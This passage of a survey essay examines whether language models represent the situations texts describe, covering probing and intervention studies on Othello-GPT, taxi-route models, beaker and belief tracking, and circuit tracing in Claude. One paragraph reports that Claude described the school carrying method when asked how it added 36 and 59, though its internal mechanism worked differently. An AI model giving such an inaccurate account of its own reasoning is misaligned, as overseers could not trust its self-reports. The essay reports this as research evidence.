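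A harder translation task had about 17 rules, and its correct answer contained none of the characters in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning turned on, which occasionally got the translation exactly right, and 0.06 for GPT-4o, the next best. The same Qwen model without reasoning scored no higher than 0.06. Writing out the steps seems to greatly improve a model's score when it has to combine many unfamiliar rules.

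Working out rules from examples may be harder than following a description. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) discusses IOLBENCH, a 2025 test based on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which models struggled to infer the grammar of unfamiliar languages from samples.

Models rely on familiar vocabulary when translating existing invented languages. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from 21 of these languages into English, scoring overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Open models averaged 35.2 on languages that borrow their words from natural ones, such as Interlingua, but only 14.5 on languages with made-up vocabularies, such as Klingon. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points on the made-up vocabularies and 5.1 on the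 borrowed ones. The model could use word meanings given in the prompt, but the gain was modest.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure written in invented words. After ten minutes, the model correctly defined a "dape" as a valid command, presumably from the repeated message "That's not a dape I recognise." Many of its other definitions were too vague to be wrong, such as "frike" as an action related to gitches.

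### When grammar overrides meaning

A model that infers meaning from sentence structure can also rely on structure too much. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with each subject area tied to particular sequences of parts of speech. When they replaced key words but kept the sequence, the largest model completed 93% of the facts correctly, whether the replacements were synonyms or antonyms. When they put the facts into a sentence pattern from another subject area, without changing the pattern's wording, accuracy fell from 94% to 40%.

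Shaib and colleagues give the example "Where is Paris undefined?", which a model might still answer with "France". A person might too, assuming that the writer had made a slip. The drop to 40% is harder to excuse, because those prompts still made sense. The models had learned an abstract pattern, as B predicts, and were using it in place of the meaning. Structure alone was not enough, though, since accuracy was only 13% with random words in the same sequence. Shaib and colleagues created this link between grammar and subject deliberately, so the results don't measure how often it misleads models in ordinary use.

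### A pattern or a situation?

The Jabberwocky translations contain evidence for and against hypothesis C, that the model represents the situation a text describes. In one example, the writer of a disguised Reddit post asks whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw "in the Splud". The reasoning model o3 turned the post into a question about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers changed "Splud" to "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead. In this second translation, the writer had searched for answers "in both English and Dutch" rather than on Google and Wikipedia, as in the first.

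Changing one word therefore altered details many sentences later, and the new details fit together. We would expect this if o3 had represented someone standing in a Dutch supermarket, but also if it had filled each gap with something that suits the Netherlands.

The sports article suggests the opposite. The original says that one great season doesn't mean we should forget the player's seven years of "relative mediocrity", but Gemini wrote "steady growth". After praise, "that doesn't mean we should forget" needs to introduce something unfavourable, so the argument in the translated sentence no longer makes sense. Gemini seems to have chosen a phrase that suits sports writing without tracking the writer's point.

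Researchers could separate B from C by retelling the story of Ana's key and the teapot, along with its control prompt, using invented words for the objects and places. The model could not then get the answer from stored associations with those words.

### Is pattern matching the opposite of intelligence?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe what the models do as pattern matching, which they consider a key ingredient of real intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Their main evidence is that people reason this way too. Most adults can define an even number, yet they often mistake numbers such as 798 for odd ones. Adults also say that any three-sided polygon is a triangle, but leave out the lopsided ones when they pick triangles from a set of pictures. On this view, people reason rigorously with the help of tools such as numerals, diagrams and language itself.

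These mistakes show that people don't always apply the rules they know, but not that human thought consists of matching patterns. Someone who calls 798 odd can usually correct the mistake by looking at the last digit. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance suggests that we can't infer what the person knows from the error alone.

Some evidence suggests that people can also do a little of what the models do. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a disguised children's story of about 600 words. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody who hadn't read the story chose it.

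Eryk Salvaggio wrote a sceptical reply to the Jabberwocky paper in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, he argues that models' importance doesn't depend on whether they think, and that they transform text rather than write it. "Transform" is a fair description of the Jabberwocky task, since a human author supplied the structure the model works from. But turning "zawk" into "chair" takes some knowledge of what people do with chairs, so calling it a transformation doesn't show what the model has learned.

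Csaba Veres calls language models "corpus models", meaning that they model their training text rather than a language. *Modelling Language* (2024) answers this older objection by arguing that the models generalise from patterns in the text instead of merely trying to reproduce it. The Jabberwocky results support this answer, since no corpus contains a translation of "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

They don't refute Bender and Koller, however, because the disguised passage and its translation are both form. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment might learn to convert one into the other without connecting the word "chair" with actual chairs.

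People disagree partly over what "pattern matching" covers. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, almost anything a model does is pattern matching. The term then fits hypotheses A, B and C alike, just as "only statistics" does. Lupyan and Yang think the models use highly abstract patterns that combine grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, but say they have "only the vaguest outlines" of how this works. Their scores compare finished texts, so we can't tell from them what the model represented while translating.

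## A model trained on game moves and its board

To find out what a model represents as it runs, researchers have to look inside it, and they need an exact record of the situation it should be representing. Board games provide this record, which stories seldom do, because a short program can work out the whole position from a list of moves. Researchers can also train a small model from scratch only on such lists, so they know exactly what is in its training data and that it includes no boards.

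### Othello written as text

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black because it lies between C5 and E5. White can reply with C6, which turns D5 white again. The transcript of these moves is "C5 C6", which doesn't mention D5 even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

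In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model called Othello-GPT on transcripts like this one. The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

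On games it had not seen, the model trained on random games had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model had not memorised its games, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new model on the rest. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Some of the test positions may have come up in training through other orders of moves, but the sequences were new.

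Memorised sequences therefore can't explain the result, which counts against hypothesis A. But the model might have learned abstract patterns in lists of moves (hypothesis B) without representing the board.

### Reading the board with a probe

The probes that researchers used to look for spelling inside models can also look for a board. To build one for Othello, researchers take four steps:

1. They run the model on many games and save the activations of one layer after each move.
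2. They use an ordinary program to work out which squares are empty, black or white at that point.
3. They train the probe to predict the state of each square from the activations, without changing the model.
4. They test the probe on examples that they kept out of its training.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of 512 activations, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities for "empty", "black" and "white". A nonlinear probe adds a layer of processing between the activations and the scores. Li and colleagues found that linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer of the model, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7%.

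Even if the activations contained only the list of moves, a powerful probe with enough examples could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board itself. Its accuracy would then reflect the probe's ability instead of the model's. As a control, the researchers trained the same nonlinear probe on an untrained copy of the network, where it got 26.2% of the squares wrong. So the probe couldn't compute the whole board from the untrained network's activations. It might still have done some of the computation on the trained network, if training had merely arranged the moves more conveniently. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still raises this caution about the original probes.

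A linear probe leaves less room for this, because it can do little more than compute weighted sums of the model's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% when it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is.

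A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If black counts as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

c = m × t

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases. So a probe for colour fails if the model stores m and t separately. The 75% accuracy is consistent with this explanation. About half the squares are filled in an average position, so a probe that could tell which squares were filled but had to guess their colour would be right on ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of squares.

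Later work has confirmed that the board is easy to read from a model's activations. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe on 1,000 held-out games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features.

### Changing the board from inside

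A probe can show that activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the predictions change as they should.

After Black opens with C5, White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If we change the model's representation of D5 from black to white, C6 no longer traps a black disc, and the legal replies become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach this position, because Black's first move always flips a disc. If the model uses the edited board to choose its moves, it should switch to the new list.

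Li and colleagues made such edits by nudging the activations until the probe read the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss with the altered board as the target, and α sets the size of each nudge. When the researchers edited a single layer, the next one could undo the change because it still received information about the original board, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

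They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move among these predictions, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Over 1,000 positions that real games can reach, predictions that ignored the edit would have had 2.68 errors on average, while the model's predictions after the edit had 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

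The impossible positions are the most persuasive part of the experiment. No training game could have included them, so the model must have applied what it had learned about boards in general. Changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its predictions to match, which is close to the evidence we required for hypothesis C.

The edit is much simpler with the "mine" and "yours" labels. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers v to the activations, x′ = x + αv, where v is their probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Such a simple edit would probably not work so well if the board representation came from the probe rather than the model.

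The model seems to use shortcuts as well as its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, the right list of legal moves sometimes appears in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. By then, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work. But editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average.

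### A board computed by local rules

Researchers have also studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post, found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of one compact procedure. One such rule might be "if the last move was C5, D5 was the opponent's and E5 was the mover's, then D5 now belongs to the mover". *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later post, defines such rules by a direction and the number of discs to flip before reaching a disc of the other colour.

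Othello's own rules are local in the same way, so this finding need not mean that the model has no real world model, although some readers have taken it as evidence of that. Counting every playable square, direction and possible number of trapped discs gives only 960 ways to capture a line. A network with a rule for each would have a long but complete account of how discs change colour, and a person who checks eight directions one at a time is doing much the same thing.

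The network's design also makes it likely that the model uses a list of rules. A program can update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so the model can't replay a long game one move per layer. One reader of the post argued that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do.

The finding is therefore better evidence about how the model computes the board than about whether it has one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work as supporting a two-step process in which the model updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. The model uses many learned patterns, as hypothesis B predicts, to build the representation that hypothesis C requires. A missing or conflicting rule could make it compute the wrong board for a rare position.

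### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also choose legal moves with almost no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

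They therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to models trained on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. Each model learned from one of three kinds of route: shortest, slightly altered shortest, or random. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time.

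The "compression" test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any sequence of turns that is possible after one route must be possible after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal turn picked at random and let the model continue. They also ran both tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, using moves instead of turns.

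| Training data | Compression score (best is 1) | Valid without detours | Valid with 1% of choices replaced | Valid with 10% replaced | Valid with 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

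The training data mattered greatly. Expert players and efficient drivers make similar choices in similar situations, so a model can predict them well without learning what would happen after a strange choice. Random games and routes include many strange choices. The table also supports the earlier findings about Othello-GPT, since the version trained on random games did well on tests designed to expose incoherent models.

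The compression score is less forgiving than it looks, because a single rejected continuation out of 30 counts as a failure. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of rejection, the model would pass only

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

of the time, which is the score for random taxi routes. A score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a model that is usually right about each continuation.

Vafa and colleagues had a second reason to doubt this model's map. They sampled 6,400 of its rides and drew the streets those rides would require. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To see whether random errors could explain this, they inserted errors into correct rides at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one.

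### Was the map wrong, or did the model lose its place?

In a reply titled *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the version of the same model trained on random routes and found a much better map than its generated routes suggested. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations when the taxi was there. They could also recover which intersection came next for 89.2% of the legal turns they tested.

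They then tested whether the model used this information by changing its activations so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection, one move from its destination. They call this edit teleportation. They checked whether the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It did in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

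According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model's rides implied impossible streets because the model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their signals overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position grows weak. The signal for another intersection can then be stronger, and the model predicts a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The start and destination were typically 32 moves apart in the map-drawing test, but 9 in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already warned that errors on such rides may come from poor long-range planning and not from a bad map.

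Strengthening the correct position signal helped, as this explanation predicts, but it was far from a complete fix. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in a detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is Firestone's procedure applied inside the model, since the researchers named an obstacle, reduced it and tested again.

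The reply also doesn't refute the original verdict on the models trained on efficient routes. The researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on the shortest routes, and it completed none of the rides in their detour test. The verdict looks right for that model but too harsh for the one trained on random routes, whose map was mostly sound.

### Planets without Newton's law

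In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then used astronomy to test whether a model that predicts well can apply what it has learned to a new task. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, but Newton explained them with a force that also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

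Next, they trained the model further on a small number of correct forces from our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining forces were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

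That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model trained on orbits had little chance of working out a planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes more force to move, so its orbit hardly depends on its own mass. Still, this disadvantage doesn't easily explain the poor results for our own solar system, or why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

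In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the format of the data. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. They found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs so that the models would learn to recover from small errors.

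Models that could use the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse very accurately (R² about 0.998) but the force less so (about 0.9). When the researchers let a model use only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and it represented the force with an R² of about 0.999. A standard approximation shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

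Here Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, so a model given only two positions also needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. A model given 100 positions can extend the ellipse instead, and Liu and colleagues found that such models predicted more accurately.

So a model that fails to represent Newton's force may still represent the orbit as Kepler did. But the reply's simulations used a simpler set-up, with the sun's pull always the same and only one time interval. Its evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the models used the quantities the probes found.

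### A board that new tasks don't use

Vafa and colleagues included Othello in the same 2025 study. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models further on a small sample of labelled games, and tested the models on other games. If a model uses the board to learn new tasks, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board. Their transformer, the same kind of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.708, so learning to predict Othello moves did not improve the score.

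The models also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. Training may explain this, because telling two such boards apart doesn't immediately help a model predict legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the tendency to the part of training that directly rewards features useful for the next token. The taxi model similarly groups intersections by their legal turns, although it also tells them apart. This grouping limits the errors when the model loses track of its location, because the intersection it confuses with the true one often allows the same turns.

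These results are consistent with those from the probes, which could read the board from a model trained on a very large number of games. The later test used small samples and measured what a model learns easily. A model can contain information about the board, and even use it to choose moves, without using it first when learning something new.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers study how well a model represents its surroundings, tracks its place in them and uses both, instead of asking whether it has a world model. That seems right, because world models come in degrees. Othello-GPT learned to track a board it never saw and kept choosing legal moves after random interruptions. The taxi model trained on random routes learned most of the map but could lose track of its location on long rides. Hypothesis C can therefore be true of a model on ordinary inputs even if it fails on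 unusual ones.

### Why web text is a harder case

Results from these small models don't automatically apply to models trained on web text. In Othello, the position determines the legal moves at every step, so tracking it lowers the loss throughout training. Gwern estimates that in ordinary writing, tracking the situation a text describes lowers the loss only slightly. The text may also leave the situation unclear, and writers lie, joke and contradict themselves.

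Web text is also more like championship games than random ones, because people choose what to write and seldom state what everyone knows, such as that grape juice is safe to drink. The Othello and taxi models trained on purposeful choices did much worse under detours than those trained on random ones. But models trained on web text are far larger, and their training data repeats the same facts in many contexts, which could help them build better representations than these experiments suggest.

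One part of the 2024 study did test such models, though only through their answers. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then gave it pairs of sets of clues that were worded differently but left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 treated the two sets consistently for only 21% of the arrangements tested, even though the researchers checked just five further statements for each. They didn't report how people do on the same test, and wrong answers alone can't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the possible arrangements or failed to use them.

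## What has been found inside models trained on web text

Researchers can test whether a model trained on ordinary text represents the situation in a story by reading and editing its activations, as they did with Othello-GPT. Most of this work uses very simple texts, in which a short program can compute what is true after each sentence.

### Draining a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used texts that list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They took BART and T5, two models already trained to restore damaged passages of ordinary text, and trained them further to predict the next instruction. They then trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the models' activations at the words that first described that beaker.

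With T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers exactly right. A program that assumes nothing ever changes would have scored 62.7%, because that many beakers ended up as they began. If the probe got all of those right, it also got

(75.5 − 62.7) / (100 − 62.7) ≈ 34%

of the changed beakers right, and more than that if it missed some of the unchanged ones. Most of this came from ordinary text. Without the extra training on beakers the score was still 74.1%, but without the training on ordinary text it was at most 62.8%.

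The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one in which the first beaker was drained and one in which the second was. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part describing the second beaker with the matching part from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, yet 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote after the edit made sense if both were empty. Without the edit, the figures were 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second. Editing the Othello board gave the same kind of evidence for hypothesis C (that the model represents the situation), but these models had learned mostly from ordinary text.

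BART and T5 process the whole input in both directions before generating output, so their activations at a beaker's first mention can reflect a later sentence in which someone drains it. GPT-3 and similar models process text from left to right, so their activations at an early word can't depend on anything that comes later. They have to represent the change in their activations at a later word, or compute the result when it is needed.

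### Looking back when asked

Later studies suggest that left-to-right models mostly work out the result when it is needed. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when asked what she believes Bob's holds.

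The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model first retrieves the position of the matching drink ("second") and then uses that position to retrieve the word "coffee" from earlier in the text.

They tested this with another story that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that the right answer, "tea", was the first drink in the story. They copied the activations at the last token of this story into the run on the original story. When they copied from layers after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it changed to "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story but was the first drink in the original. It would explain this if the copied activations represented "the first drink" and the model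 then looked up that drink in the original story.

If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model also looks up what the observed character did. Changing the activations at the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. The model therefore represents who knows what, at least in these stories. But each experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model already answered correctly, and the prompt explained when to answer "unknown". The models were also instruction-tuned, so the results don't show how much of this a model learns from next-token prediction alone.

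In Bob and Carla's story, objects stay where they are put. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps a running record of seven boxes as objects are added, removed and moved, before a question about one box. At the last word before the answer, probes of CodeLlama-13B correctly located a mentioned object less than 30% of the time. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only after the question specifies a box.

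This doesn't count against C by itself, because a person with the text in front of them might also ignore seven boxes until somebody asks about one. It matters more whether looking back gives the right answer, and Tang and colleagues found a flaw in how the models do it. When an object leaves a box, the models mark the object as removed, without regard to the box it was in. Erasing this mark at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, while the same edit at the box number had no effect.

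The shortcut always works on the usual test because no object appears in two boxes. The researchers therefore predicted that it would fail on three kinds of text, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
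| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first row is weak evidence, because a reader might assume that the writer gave the wrong box number, as with the altered riddles. That explanation doesn't apply to the second row. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in the failed cases, both models included the pill in their answers about three quarters of the time, so the shortcut had caused most of those failures. These models represent what a box contains when they answer, but they build that representation partly from a rule ("removed things are gone") that is usually, but not always, right.

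### A map that the model may not use

The grape juice story also requires knowledge that it doesn't state, such as whether grape juice is safe to drink. Places and dates are convenient for testing such knowledge because the right answers are numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names from around the world through Llama-2 base models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. On names not used in training the probes, the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For places within New York City, it reached only 0.36.

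Even if a model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could produce a map by learning where the countries are and putting every place at the centre of its country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry.

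Even a good map would not rule out hypothesis A, that the model has learned only which phrases occur together, because writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. Earlier researchers had recovered rough maps of a few hundred cities from word counts.

A model may also contain the map without using it, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Their clearest test of use concerned dates instead of places. They found one neuron in the smallest model whose activity followed release dates, and gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. They only conjectured that such representations are part of a model of the world that Llama-2 uses for reasoning, and did not claim to have found that model.

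### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Two years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed a model using knowledge of places in two linked steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also tested the made-up name Michael Batkin, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", since the two words often occur together, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

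To find out, the researchers built a second network that imitates the first but uses 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features influenced the answer. The features for Texas were active even though the prompt doesn't mention it, and together with features for "capital" they raised the probability of "Austin".

The tracing describes the imitation, so the researchers checked the result in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a direct link from Dallas to a capital can't explain the new answer. However, the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step route.

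The same study looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works from the last digits and concludes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and lies within 5 of 92 is 95. In general, this method is right whenever

|estimate − true sum| < 5

so the estimate can be fairly rough. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, however, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

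Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition from the explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process during training. So a model's account of its method is poor evidence about that method. The same caution applies to GPT-3's claim that it understood Lacker's questions about bonks and quoits, and to the reasons models gave for walking to the car wash.

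The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Hypothesis A can't easily explain why the model uses the same component for sums and for references, which share almost no wording.

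If GPT-4 adds in a similar way, this may also help explain why it did so badly in base 9. A memorised table of last digits for base 10 gives the wrong digit whenever a column carries in base 9.

### Concepts that never reach the output

In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that finds such unspoken steps more directly. It refines the logit lens, which Vogel used on the seahorse emoji. Before they turn a layer's activations into words, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for what the later layers usually do. If h is the activations at some layer and h_final those at the last layer, they compute

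J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the table that turns final activations into token scores, and "norm" rescales the numbers. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in each text. The highest-scoring words are therefore ones that the activations would make the model likely to say at some point, in a typical context.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently computing 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction in the activations with the "Rugby" direction, the model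 named rugby.

The study also shows that a concept can influence a model without appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the next word of a passage about past events, its predictions fitted the tense, but "past" was not among the lens's top words. It appeared only when they asked when the events took place. So even if "poison" did not appear in the lens while a model read the grape juice story, the model could still have a representation of danger.

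The paper compares these representations with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious. Two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. A, B and C depend little on whether the comparison holds, since a model could track the contents of a glass with or without anything like consciousness.

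### Selected examples and parallel rules

People who doubt that models represent much of the world can accept all these experiments and still object that researchers chose the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes from that quarter. They call these examples existence proofs, meaning that the mechanisms occur somewhere in the model. On the other prompts, the model might work similarly but be harder to trace, or it might not use clear steps.

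Even where the method works, its explanations are also partial. The imitation network doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so the analysis includes the difference as an error term. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, and takes the attention patterns from the original run. Some effects of an edit on other features follow automatically from how the researchers make the edit, so they put most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

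A more interesting objection is that the mechanisms look like a collection of shallow rules. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it links Dallas directly to Austin as well as identifying Texas first. It adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a lookup table for the last digit. In medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues found many rules of thumb running in parallel, some more medically sound than others. The rule that removed things are gone is another example.

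Parallel rules could produce exactly the partial drops in accuracy that altered puzzles cause. Suppose a model chooses between two answers at temperature 1. One rule adds 2 to the score of the famous answer, and another adds 3 to the score of whichever answer fits the situation. On the original puzzle both rules support the same answer, which gets a probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.99

On the altered puzzle they support different answers, and the right one gets only

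1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

The model's strongest rule followed the situation, but someone who saw only the drop from 99% to 73% might conclude that the model had been reciting the famous answer all along. The car wash results are similar, since the need for the car lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount instead of ruling it out. A collection of rules is therefore compatible with C as long as at least one of them depends on a representation of what the text describes, though the other rules can outweigh it.

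### When would this be understanding?

Two of the researchers who defended the taxi model's map have proposed an account of what such mechanisms amount to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about mechanisms undermine the idea that models only imitate language, but only in combination with a theory of understanding. Theirs has three levels:

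- A model understands a concept if it connects the different ways in which the same thing can appear, for example by using one feature for Texas whether or not the text names it.
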